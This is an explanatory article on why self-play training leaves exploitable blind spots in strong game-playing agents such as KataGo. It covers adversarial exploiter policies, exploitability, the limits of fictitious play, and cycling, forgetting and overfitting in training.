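# Why self-play training leaves exploitable blind spots in highly capable agents

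## Self-play training and what it means for an agent to be exploitable

Self-play trains a game-playing program on games against current or recent versions of itself. The program starts with random moves and learns from the results of its games, with no human games to imitate. This method has produced programs that play Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) better than any person. Yet some of these programs repeatedly lose to opponents that a casual player can beat.

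The best-documented case comes from Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Researchers call such a program an exploiter, or an adversarial policy, and the frozen program it attacks the victim. Training the exploiter took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting the team estimates is far stronger than the best human players. Yet the exploiter plays Go poorly. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade, after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server.

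People who play KataGo in the ordinary way still need an advantage to beat it. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played it in a three-game match with a two-stone head start, which the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 put at about 17 points in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo also had only 20 seconds for each move. Shin lost the first game and won the other two, according to *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026). Kellin Pelrine, an amateur on the team that built the exploiter, learned its strategy by studying its games, as *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) recounts, and beat an earlier KataGo bot even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

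### The rules of Go and one lost game

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones stay where they are placed unless they are captured. The empty points directly above, below, left and right of a stone are its liberties. A stone has up to four liberties in the middle of the board, three at the edge and two in a corner. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties; diagonal contact does not count. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and removes it from the board.

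An eye is a separate space inside a group, as the British Go Association's *How to Play* explains. If a surrounded group has only a single one-point eye, the opponent can fill all the outside liberties and then capture the group by playing in the eye. If it has two, the opponent would have to fill both at once, because a stone in either one alone would have no liberties. A group with two eyes is therefore permanently alive, and a surrounded group that cannot make two is usually dead, even while its stones are still on the board. KataGo's rules page gives a strict definition of safety for computer use, in which a group is "pass-alive" if the opponent could not capture it even with unlimited consecutive moves.

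A game of Go ends when the players pass in succession. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them. Programs need rules that don't depend on agreement. KataGo trained on variants of the rules written by John Tromp and Bill Taylor, which take up ten lines on Tromp's page *The game of Go*. Players score one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point that connects only to their colour. White usually receives a few extra points for moving second. Under such rules an early pass can be a blunder, because a stray enemy stone that any person would call dead can still stop the empty points around it from scoring. An earlier exploiter by the same team won this way against KataGo playing without look-ahead.

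Another rule, superko, forbids any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of the whole board. Without it, Black could capture a stone, White could recapture, and the board would be back where it was. The rule also guarantees that every game ends, because 361 points allow only a finite number of arrangements.

In a game that Wang and colleagues analyse move by move, the exploiter plays White and KataGo plays Black. White opens poorly, and before move 10 KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90%. At move 20 White starts a small group in one quarter of the board that a strong player would consider dead. Elsewhere White stays near the edges and leaves the centre to Black. From move 74 White uses the "dead" stones to help surround a Black group that has grown into a loop, a chain of stones that joins up with itself. Surrounding it takes more than 100 moves. Until White's move 189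 Black can save the loop with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. KataGo plays elsewhere, loses the loop and therefore loses the game.

In ten sample games on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the exploiter used the cyclic attack against a version of KataGo with a patch for the passing mistake. The exploiter won eight games, seven of them by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

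### One round of AlphaZero-style training

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, set out the training procedure of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, and KataGo follows it with refinements. A round starts with a neural network that takes in a position and has two outputs, or heads. The policy head gives a probability *p* for each move. The value head gives a single number *v*, an estimate of the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. (KataGo's value head gives a chance of winning, which carries the same information.)

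A search then improves on the network's proposal. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is look-ahead that grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position. Each step of the search, or visit, walks down the tree to a position that is not yet in it, and the network evaluates that position. At every fork where the searching player is to move, the walk takes the move with the highest total of

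average value + α × *p* × √(*N* − 1) / (1 + *n*)

Here the average value is the mean estimate over everything the search has explored below that move, *N* is the number of positions explored from the fork onward, *n* is the number explored from that move onward, and α is a constant. The search explores moves with a high *p* early. As *n* grows, the bonus shrinks and the choice depends increasingly on the average value. At the opponent's forks, the walk uses the same two heads and takes the move that looks worst for the searching player. AlphaZero ran 800 such walks for each move in training.

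The search returns a new set of move probabilities, π, in proportion to how often the walks chose each move. The agent draws its move from π, the search runs again for the other side, and the game goes on until the rules give a result, *z*. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ, for positions from games like this one, to reduce the loss

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The squared difference trains the value head to predict the actual result. If *v* was 0.8 and the player to move went on to lose, this term is (−1 − 0.8)², or 3.24, which produces a large correction. The logarithmic term trains the policy head to match the search's choice, so that next time the network suggests that move without the 800 walks it took to find. The final term only keeps the parameters small.

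The updated network plays the next games, and its search is better because both heads have improved. Its opponent is always at its own level, so the difficulty rises gradually and automatically. AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go in 34 hours, and after eight hours it had surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

The outcome *z* comes from a game in which the agent played both sides, so the value head's output *v* predicts how the agent would do against itself. Likewise, the policy head's output π is a response to an opponent that uses the same network. No term in the loss involves any other kind of opponent.

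Wang and colleagues kept most of this loop for their exploiter but changed the opponent. The exploiter played all its training games against frozen versions of KataGo and learned only from its own turns. In its tree search, it used KataGo's policy head to choose KataGo's moves, so the team needed to query KataGo's network but not read its parameters. The exploiter's own network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's 40, and started from random values. Because a random player almost never beats KataGo, the team began with early, weak versions and switched to a stronger one each time the exploiter was winning more than half of its games (later, three quarters).

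### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

Go, chess and rock-paper-scissors are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A strategy is a complete rule for choosing moves, possibly with some randomness. Let *u*(σ, τ) be the average score of a player who uses strategy σ against an opponent who uses τ. The best response to σ, written *b*(σ), is the opposing strategy that gives σ its lowest average score. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the same average score, called the value of the game *V*\*, and an equilibrium strategy averages at least that much against any opponent.

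Exploitability is the shortfall from this guarantee. In the definition that Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, use, it is

exploitability(σ) = *V*\* − *u*(σ, *b*(σ))

with an average over the two seats where the players' roles differ, as Black's and White's do. It is zero exactly when σ is an equilibrium strategy, a fact that *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) takes as its starting point for games with more players.

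In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the value is 0 and the equilibrium strategy plays each option a third of the time. Suppose a player picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. This player gains an average of 0.25 a round against constant scissors and breaks even against constant rock. Against constant paper, the player loses half the rounds and wins a quarter, an average of −0.25. Constant paper is therefore the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.25.

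Always playing paper beats a player who always picks rock, but it loses every time to scissors. *StratFormer* (2026) makes the general point that a best response can itself be highly exploitable when the opponent is not the one it assumes. Equilibrium play is safe against everyone, but Timbers and colleagues note that it only ties, on average, with a player who always picks rock. An exploiter can beat KataGo and still lose to a novice because it approximates a best response to KataGo and was rewarded in training only for beating KataGo.

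### What a trained exploiter can and cannot prove

Computing an exact best response requires going through the whole game. This is feasible in Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with six cards and 936 distinguishable situations, but not in Go, which has roughly 10¹⁷⁰ decision points. In large games, researchers can instead approximate a best response by freezing the agent, treating it as part of the environment, and training a second agent to beat it.

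Such an exploiter can do no better than the true best response, so the shortfall it produces is a lower bound on exploitability. Suppose an exploiter trained against the rock-heavy player above learns to play rock and paper equally often. It wins 0.125 a round on average, which proves that the player's exploitability is at least 0.125. The true figure is 0.25. If the exploiter had learned to play only scissors, it would have lost on average, and the researcher would have learned nothing about the player's weakness.

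The same arithmetic applies to KataGo. If a win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0, and each side plays Black in half of the games, the value of the game is 0.5 by symmetry. KataGo scored about 0.03 against the exploiter, so its exploitability at that setting is at least about 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5.

The bound can be loose, as Timbers and colleagues found in games where they knew the true exploitability. Their neural-network exploiter recovered about 86% of it against a random player in Leduc hold'em, and 69% against a player who always calls in a much larger poker game. In chess, their exploiter beat a copy of AlphaZero saved after 50,000 training steps but failed against copies saved after 100,000 or more. They suspect that it never won a game it could learn from. If so, its failure is not evidence that the later copies lacked exploitable weaknesses.

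A high exploitability score also needs careful interpretation. By this measure, a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that resigns every game, because a best response plays that line every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest looking at how much training an exploiter needs. Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo had weaknesses, since perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go, and they tracked how much training it took to find one.

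The exploiter beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the exploiter, a pattern called non-transitivity. The losses to amateurs rule out the possibility, left open by the exploiter's low training requirements, that the team had simply found a more efficient way to train a stronger Go player. However, when the exploiter played people, its search still assumed they would move like KataGo. The team conjectures that a better model of the exploiter's human opponents would not have helped much, since it transfers poorly even between versions of KataGo.

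The exploiter found a blind spot, a class of positions that an otherwise strong agent consistently misjudges. It helps to separate three questions when explaining a blind spot.

- *Which positions does the agent train on?* KataGo had played about 57 million games against itself by the time of the attack. How often each position occurs in such games is the self-play distribution, and loops of stones are normally very rare.
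- *What does the agent learn from them?* The network has no separate entry for each position. It covers all of them with one set of shared parameters, which is known as function approximation, and a pattern that gives right answers on common shapes may give wrong ones on a rare shape.
- *How do its developers measure its strength?* The usual measure is the Elo rating, a single number per player, fitted so that rating differences predict win rates. Silver and colleagues computed AlphaZero's ratings during training from games among its own successive versions and one outside program.

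An agent could meet many loops in training and still misjudge them, in which case more games of the same kind would not help. Its rating could also climb while it misjudges them, as long as no opponent in its rated games builds one. Go players had used KataGo as a sparring partner and analysis tool since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before they trained a program to look for such weaknesses.

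## When self-play provably reaches equilibrium, and which conditions neural networks break

Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. The proofs hold under conditions that a neural network learning Go does not meet. Some of those conditions matter in Go, while others matter mainly in games such as poker, where players hide information.

### Fictitious play

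George Brown proposed the oldest of these procedures, fictitious play, in 1951. Two players play the same game repeatedly. Before each round, each player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action, treats those frequencies as the opponent's strategy, and plays a best response to them. Julia Robinson proved that same year that the exploitability of each player's average play falls to zero in any two-player zero-sum game. The result can fail outside zero-sum games. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, mention a game by Shapley, with three actions per player, in which fictitious play never converges.

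Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the theorem's guarantee and its limits. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Yuanhao Wang, 2025) gives the exact sequence of moves when both players start with rock and break ties between equally good actions in the order rock, paper, scissors. The players then always make the same choice, so this is literally self-play.

After one round, the history is all rock, and the best response is paper. After two rounds, it is one rock and one paper. Against that mixture, paper averages +0.5, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so both players choose paper again. After three rounds, paper and scissors are equally good, and the tie rule selects paper. The history is now one rock and three papers, against which scissors averages +0.5. The players choose scissors for five rounds, then rock for seven, paper for nine, and so on.

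| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average | Exploitability of the latest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 900 | 280 | 300 | 320 | 0.022 | 1 |
| 90,000 | 29,800 | 30,000 | 30,200 | 0.0022 | 1 |

The average strategy approaches one third for each action, but every best response is a single fixed action with the maximum exploitability of 1. A player who stopped after 90,000 rounds and kept only the latest best response would always play scissors and lose every round to rock. The self-play results would not reveal this weakness, because every round of self-play is a tie.

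When a game has many equilibria, the average strategy may not converge to any one of them. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proves that this convergence is impossible in some zero-sum games, however the players break ties. This is harmless for a player who only wants to avoid being exploited, since the average still approaches the set of equilibrium strategies, all of which have zero exploitability.

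Slow convergence is a more serious limitation. In the table, playing a hundred times as many rounds reduces the exploitability of the average tenfold, so exploitability falls as *t*^(−1/2), where *t* is the number of rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play always converges at least this fast. Robinson's proof guarantees only a rate of *t*^(−1/(*m*+*n*−2)) for a game in which one player has *m* actions and the other has *n*.

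Daskalakis and Pan refuted the strong form of Karlin's conjecture with a game in which each player names a number from 1 to *n*, and one pays the other a unit if the numbers match. If an adversary decides every tie, the error can shrink as slowly as *t*^(−1/*n*). With ten numbers, halving the error then takes about 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as many rounds. But under a fixed tie rule, the error in the same game shrinks at Karlin's rate. Yuanhao Wang then found a game with ten actions, and no ties after the first round, in which the rate is *t*^(−1/3). Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, extended this to *t*^(−1/*k*) for every whole number *k* ≥ 2, with a computer-checked proof. Their game for *k* = 8 has 76 actions per player.

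The researchers built these worst cases deliberately. In simulations by Daskalakis and Pan, play seemed to converge at about Karlin's rate in games with random payoffs. But in Go, an "action" in the sense of these theorems is a complete plan with a reply to every position, and there are so many such plans that Robinson's bound is of no practical use.

### Fictitious play in games with many moves

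*Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) extends fictitious play to games played as a sequence of moves. Its version stores a probability for each move in each situation, so the computation per iteration grows with the number of situations rather than with the far larger number of complete plans.

In each situation, the average must weight each strategy by how often the player's own choices under that strategy lead there. Suppose a player mixes an old strategy and a new one in equal parts. The player's choices lead to a certain situation 90% of the time under the old strategy, which then bets, and 10% of the time under the new one, which then folds. The mixture should bet 90% of the times it reaches that situation, not half. In the toy poker game Leduc hold'em, Heinrich and colleagues found that simple averaging in each situation gave noisy results,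 while the correct weights reliably came much closer to equilibrium.

Their convergence theorem allows approximate best responses as long as the errors shrink to zero over time. The weight of the newest response in the average must also shrink to zero, but slowly enough that the weights sum to infinity, because otherwise the average could stop moving before it reached equilibrium. Each iteration also goes through every state of the game.

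A shrinking weight also makes learning easier, because the opponent changes little between iterations. If scores run from −1 to +1 and the newest strategy enters the average with weight 1/1,000, a response that was optimal before the update is at most 0.002 below optimal after it. A learner can therefore improve its previous response instead of starting over.

Going through every state is impractical in large games, so Heinrich and colleagues also built a version that learns from sampled games. It uses reinforcement learning to approximate the best response and counts past moves to track the average strategy. In a poker endgame with about 10 million states, this version reached an exploitability of 0.11 after 30 seconds, while the full computation was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds. They left open whether the sampled version is guaranteed to converge when computation per iteration is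 limited.

### The no-regret theorem

A broader result covers many learning methods at once. Let player 1 use strategies σ₁, …, σ_T over *T* rounds and player 2 use τ₁, …, τ_T, and let *u*(σ, τ) be player 1's average score. A player's regret is the difference between what the best single strategy would have earned in hindsight and what the player actually earned:

*R*₁ = max_σ Σ *u*(σ, τ_t) − Σ *u*(σ_t, τ_t)

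*R*₂ = Σ *u*(σ_t, τ_t) − min_τ Σ *u*(σ_t, τ)

The theorem, which *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (2024) credits to Freund and Schapire (1999), is that the two average strategies σ̄ and τ̄ form an approximate equilibrium with an error of at most (*R*₁ + *R*₂)/*T*. The proof is short. Adding the two regrets cancels the scores that the players actually earned. Playing τ̄ means picking one of the *T* past strategies at random before the game, so Σ *u*(σ, τ_t) = *T* · *u*(σ, τ̄), and likewise for σ̄. Hence

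(*R*₁ + *R*₂)/*T* = max_σ *u*(σ, τ̄) − min_τ *u*(σ̄, τ)

The right-hand side is the highest score anyone can get against τ̄ minus the lowest score an opponent can hold σ̄ to. The value of the game, *V*\*, lies between these two scores, so their difference is the exploitability of σ̄ plus the exploitability of τ̄. Neither exploitability can be negative, so each is at most (*R*₁ + *R*₂)/*T*. The difference between the two scores also limits what either player could gain by abandoning the average strategy, so the pair is an approximate equilibrium.

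In the rock-paper-scissors run, all 900 rounds were ties, so each player earned 0. Constant rock would have won 320 rounds and lost 300, earning 20. Each player's regret is therefore 20, and the bound is 40/900, or 0.044, which matches the sum of the two players' exploitabilities of 0.022 each.

If both regrets grow more slowly than *T*, the error goes to zero. Standard methods with small enough steps keep regret to the order of √*T* against any opponent (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025, *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*). Fictitious play does not guarantee this. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows the rule can predict every choice and win every round, so the player scores −*T* over *T* rounds. The totals that always playing rock, always playing paper and always playing scissors would have scored add up to zero, so the best of them is at least 0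 and the player's regret is at least *T*. When both players follow the rule, however, their total regret grows more slowly than *T*, as Robinson's theorem implies.

The guarantee covers σ̄ and τ̄ only. The final strategies σ_T and τ_T may be as exploitable as constant scissors.

### Backward induction in games like Go

Players randomise in rock-paper-scissors and poker to avoid being predictable. In Go both players see the whole board and move in turn, and an optimal player can announce every reply in advance without losing anything. Backward induction finds such a strategy by working from the end of the game. It gives each finished game its result and then goes back one move at a time. If *v*(*s*) is the value of position *s* to the player whose turn it is,

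*v*(*s*) = max over moves *a* of −*v*(*s* after *a*)

with a minus sign because the turn passes to the opponent. A player who always chooses a move that attains the maximum plays optimally.

For example, suppose two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A pile of one or two is a win for the player to move, who can take the whole pile. A pile of three is a loss, since either move leaves the opponent a winning pile. Four and five are wins, because the player can leave three. The pattern continues, so every multiple of three is a loss for the player to move.

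Exact self-play can reach the same answer from arbitrary starting values. A program keeps a table with an entry for each pile and repeatedly updates every entry with the formula above. After *k* passes, all positions at most *k* moves from the end have the right value. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes self-play as provably convergent in zero-sum games with perfect information, where nothing is hidden from the players. This argument proves convergence for a program that updates every position.

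A program that updates only the positions in its own games can keep making mistakes in positions those games never reach. Suppose it starts with seven stones and correctly takes one, leaving six. Its copy on the other side always takes one from six, and the program wins from five. A pile of four never comes up, so the program may still play it badly, for example by taking two. An opponent can exploit this mistake by taking two stones from six. The program then takes two of the remaining four, and the opponent takes the last two. Training doesn't favour taking two from six, because against correct play it loses just as surely as taking one.

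To be unexploitable, a program needs a correct move at every position an opponent can force, including those that arise only from the opponent's bad moves. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) shows that a program can choose a move from some equilibrium at every position and still be highly exploitable, because moves from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium when combined. In games with perfect information, this problem does not arise if the moves come from an equilibrium that is optimal from every position, such as one found by backward induction.

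Go has an enormous number of such positions. If the agent always gives the same reply to the same position, and the opponent has about 350 options on each of ten turns, there are about 10²⁵ possible sequences. Even if the order of the ten moves didn't matter, more than 10¹⁸ would remain. KataGo's 57 million self-play games contain perhaps 10¹⁰ positions.

### What AlphaZero-style training does instead

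| Condition | Results that depend on it | AlphaZero-style training |
|---|---|---|
| Best responses with no error, or with errors that shrink to zero | Fictitious play | A limited search improves on the current network's moves |
| An average over past strategies | Fictitious play and the no-regret theorem | The current network plays both sides, and training keeps no average strategy |
| Correct values at every position an opponent can force | Backward induction; the full version of fictitious play for sequential games also covers every state | The network trains on positions from the agent's own games |
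| A separate entry for each position | Exact self-play with a table | All positions share one set of parameters |

AlphaZero's search falls far short of computing a best response. It only looks for a better move assuming that both sides will continue much as the current network predicts. Fictitious play would require a best response at every iteration, and Wang and colleagues needed a separate training run to approximate a single one against KataGo.

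Dropping the average would make a rock-paper-scissors player easy to exploit. In Go, a deterministic strategy can be optimal, so dropping the average is not a flaw in itself, but it can still do harm during training. A best response to the latest opponent may play badly in positions that opponent never reaches, as in the pile of four, and successive best responses can then cycle.

With a table, the program would have to visit each position to learn anything about it, and Go has too many positions for full coverage. A neural network shares parameters across positions, so it can evaluate a position it has never seen by its resemblance to others. This makes strong play possible after only about 10¹⁰ positions. However, an update for common positions also changes the network's output for rare ones, and no theorem guarantees that the change is an improvement.

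### What theorists have proved about approximate versions

Some of the conditions can be relaxed. *On The Convergence Of Policy Iteration-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes AlphaZero as a form of policy iteration, which alternates between estimating how well the current strategy does and improving it by lookahead. Earlier proofs for estimates from simulated games assumed that the games started from every state or from a fixed set of states. Its proof works with the states that the current strategy visits, as long as the lookahead is deep enough, but it covers only problems with a single decision-maker. For two-player zero-sum games, *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) proves that a simple form of policy iteration converges with enough lookahead, and notes that very large problems also need function approximation.

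The lookahead in such theorems is more thorough than the search in a Go program. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) explains that classical minimax search tries every move, since a seemingly harmless one may hide a deep attack, whereas Monte Carlo tree search skips some moves by design.

Another difficulty is that the guarantees for lookahead may not hold for AlphaZero. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), each level of exact lookahead shrinks the error in the value estimates by a factor γ, the discount applied to later rewards. AlphaZero's loss for Go has no discount, so a win after 300 moves counts as much as a win after 100. With γ = 1, this argument guarantees no reduction in error unless the lookahead reaches the end of the game. The survey also states that lookahead is certain to improve on a strategy if it starts from that strategy's true values, but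 not if it starts from an arbitrary approximation, such as the one a value head supplies.

A program can play perfectly with a crude value head as long as no estimate is too far off. Suppose every position is either a win (+1) or a loss (−1) for the program, and it looks one move ahead. If every estimate is off by less than 1, all winning moves have positive estimates and all losing moves have negative ones, so the program always picks a winning move when there is one. But if the value head gives +0.98 to a single lost position, an opponent who can steer the game there may win every time.

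Training does little to prevent large errors at rare positions, because the loss is an average over the positions in self-play games. If one position in a million has an error of 1.98, these errors add only 1.98² / 1,000,000, or about 0.000004, to the average squared error. A guarantee against every opponent requires a limit on the largest error at the positions an opponent can force, and a low average error does not ensure that.

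None of these results guarantees that a deep network trained in the AlphaZero style reaches equilibrium, or that its exploitability falls below any particular level. Experiments on solvable games also give reason for caution. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites an argument by Zhou and Riis that such agents can become champions without becoming experts, especially in impartial games like the pile of stones, where both players have the same moves available. In solved games, researchers can compare an agent's values and moves directly with the correct ones, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) does. They cannot do this for Go on a full board, which has not been solved.

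### Should the failure have been a surprise?

Naive self-play can fail to produce unexploitable strategies in rock-paper-scissors and poker, where an agent that keeps only its latest best response can remain fully exploitable forever. Some researchers who study multi-agent systems consider this failure textbook material, but it applies to Go only in a weaker form. Exact self-play converges in Go without averaging, although a best response to one opponent may contain errors that this opponent never exposes. Such errors make a weakness possible, but that is not enough reason to expect a program stronger than any human to lose almost every game to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

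Wang and colleagues describe an expectation that self-play would produce robust agents because it is adversarial. Adversarial training does help image classifiers to some extent. An attacker looks for images that the current classifier gets wrong, and the classifier then trains on them. In self-play, however, the opponent chooses its moves with the same network as the agent instead of searching specifically for the agent's errors. If that network rates a doomed group as safe, it does so for both sides, so the opponent's search is unlikely to devote many visits to attacking it.

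Before their experiments, Wang and colleagues also thought it plausible that a professional-level Go program had come close to equilibrium. An exploiter could then have gained only a small margin. KataGo's losses rule that out, but they do not contradict the convergence theorems, because its training never met the theorems' conditions. Each unmet condition should affect an agent differently. If the lack of averaging is to blame, the agent should lose old weaknesses and later regain them. If coverage is to blame, training on the missing positions should help. If the network still misjudges similar positions after that training, that would suggest a problem with how it generalises.

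## Cycling, forgetting and overfitting to the current opponent

When an agent trains against its latest self, each version can beat the one before it without the agent getting stronger overall. The agent may cycle through strategies because each one counters the previous one. It may forget how to counter a strategy that its opponents have stopped using. It may also learn habits that work only against the opponent it trained with. These failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may not fix the others.

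### An orbit in rock-paper-scissors

Fictitious play jumps to a best response in every round, whereas a neural network changes its strategy gradually. Multiplicative weights is a simple learning rule that also makes gradual changes. After each round, the player multiplies each action's probability by *e*^(η × score), where η is the step size and the score is the action's average payoff against the opponent's current strategy. The player then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

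Suppose both players share one strategy, as in self-play, and start from the earlier rock-heavy one (50% rock, 25% paper, 25% scissors). Paper averages +0.25 against it, scissors −0.25 and rock 0. With η = 1, the rule multiplies the probability of paper by 1.28 and that of scissors by 0.78. After rescaling, the players choose rock 49% of the time, paper 32% and scissors 19%. The probability of paper keeps growing until paper is the most common choice, which makes scissors profitable.

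| Step | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| 9 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 12 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 14 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.80 |

By step 14 the players favour rock again, more heavily than before. Every step shifted probability towards actions that were doing well at the time, yet exploitability rose from 0.25 to 0.80.

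The strategy spirals outward because each step shrinks the product of the three probabilities. This product is largest at the equilibrium, where it equals 1/27, and approaches zero as the probability of any action does. The three actions' scores always sum to zero, so their multipliers have a product of 1, and only the rescaling can change the product of the probabilities. The rescaling divides each probability by the weighted average of the multipliers. That average is greater than 1 everywhere except at the equilibrium, because the average score against an identical opponent is 0 and the exponential function curves upwards. Dividing by it therefore shrinks the product. Smaller steps slow the spiral, and in the limit of infinitely small steps the product stays constant and the strategy follows a closed loop around the equilibrium.

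Plain gradient learning does no better. In simulations in *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026), it had an exploitability of 1.999 after 5,000 steps of rock-paper-scissors. The maximum is 2 because the measure adds the two players' exploitabilities.

### The recurrence theorem

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that such loops are typical of a large family of learning rules called "follow the regularised leader". A player using one of these rules chooses the strategy that maximises the total score so far minus a penalty that favours mixing. The family includes multiplicative weights and a form of gradient learning.

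The theorem concerns two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions, and it assumes infinitely small steps. For almost every starting point, the players' strategies return infinitely often to points arbitrarily close to where they began, so they never converge.

The proof tracks the differences between the total scores of a player's actions. An action's payoff depends only on the opponent's strategy, so the learning process preserves volume, meaning that a region of starting points can change shape but cannot shrink to a point. A generalisation of the product above also stays constant, which keeps the differences bounded. Poincaré showed in 1890 that a process with both properties keeps returning close to its starting point.

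The same learners' average regret falls in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the time spent learning. By the no-regret theorem, their average strategies therefore approach equilibrium quickly, even while their latest strategies keep cycling.

### Forgetting an answer the agent once had

Perfect memory would not stop the cycle in rock-paper-scissors, because every action loses to another, so there is always a profitable switch. Forgetting, by contrast, can happen even when one strategy could counter every opponent.

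Suppose an early version of a chess program often tries a crude attack on the king, and later versions learn to refute it. The program then stops attacking in this way, and the resulting positions disappear from its training games, so the loss no longer depends on how the network plays them. But updates for other positions still change the shared parameters and may gradually destroy the refutation, even though the program could have kept it without giving up anything it learned later.

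Cycling and forgetting can look alike, since in both cases an agent loses to a strategy that it used to beat, but they call for different remedies. Games against old opponents reward a network for retaining its old answers, but they do not necessarily stop a cycle that comes from the game itself.

### Overfitting to a training partner

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much agents come to depend on the opponent they trained with. They trained pairs of agents, each with its own network and each treating the other as part of its environment. They repeated the training several times, changing only the random seed. They then had the first player from one run play 100 episodes with the second player from another, for every combination of runs.

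If *D* is the average score of pairs that trained together and *O* the average score of pairs from different runs, the proportional loss is

(*D* − *O*) / *D*

This test is called joint-policy correlation. A loss near zero means the agents play as well with an unfamiliar agent trained the same way as they do with the agents they trained with.

In the main game, laser tag, two agents move around a grid and fire light beams at each other. An agent that hits its opponent twice earns a point, and the opponent returns to a starting location. The score counts both players' points, so the game is not zero-sum in this form. On the smallest map, where the agents could see almost everything, pairs that trained together averaged 30.44 and mixed pairs averaged 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On a larger map the reported loss was 62.5%, although the reported averages, 23.06 and 9.06, give a loss of 60.7%. On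 the largest map the loss was 71.7%.

The loss almost vanished in two other games on similar grids. It was 0.3% when the agents collected apples and could not tag each other, and 2.2% when each had to reach a destination. The researchers attribute this to the agents having little need to react to each other. These small losses make it unlikely that the laser-tag losses came simply from some runs producing worse agents than others.

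Lanctot and colleagues then trained agents against mixtures of earlier strategies. The losses on the three laser-tag maps fell to 5.5%, 8.2% and 15.0%, which supports the view that the narrow choice of training partners had caused the higher losses.

The experiment shows that an agent's results against its training partner can be a poor guide to its results against an equally trained agent it has never played. In self-play with a single network, the partner is even less like a new opponent, because both sides share every parameter. The lower joint score does not establish exploitability, however, since nobody trained an opponent to attack the agents in the experiment.

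### How large self-play systems guarded against these failures

AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, generated its training games with the best player found so far. As Silver and colleagues describe, a newly trained network replaced that player only if it won 55% of their test games. This test guards against updates that make the agent worse against the previous best player, but networks that beat each other in a cycle can keep passing it forever. In rock-paper-scissors, paper beats rock, scissors beats paper, and rock beats scissors, so each would replace the last with a score of 100%.

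AlphaZero dropped the test and continually updated one network. It still beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, by 60 games to 40. Any cycling in training without the test was evidently not severe enough to prevent very strong play at Go, though a match against one opponent cannot show how AlphaZero would do against an exploiter.

OpenAI took a different precaution with OpenAI Five, its program for the team video game Dota 2. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the agent played 80% of its training games against its latest parameters and 20% against past versions. This was meant to prevent "strategy collapse", in which an agent forgets how to play a wide variety of opponents because a narrow set of strategies is enough to beat its predecessor. Each past version had a score that fell whenever the current agent beat it, so versions that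 no longer offered any challenge were chosen less often as opponents.

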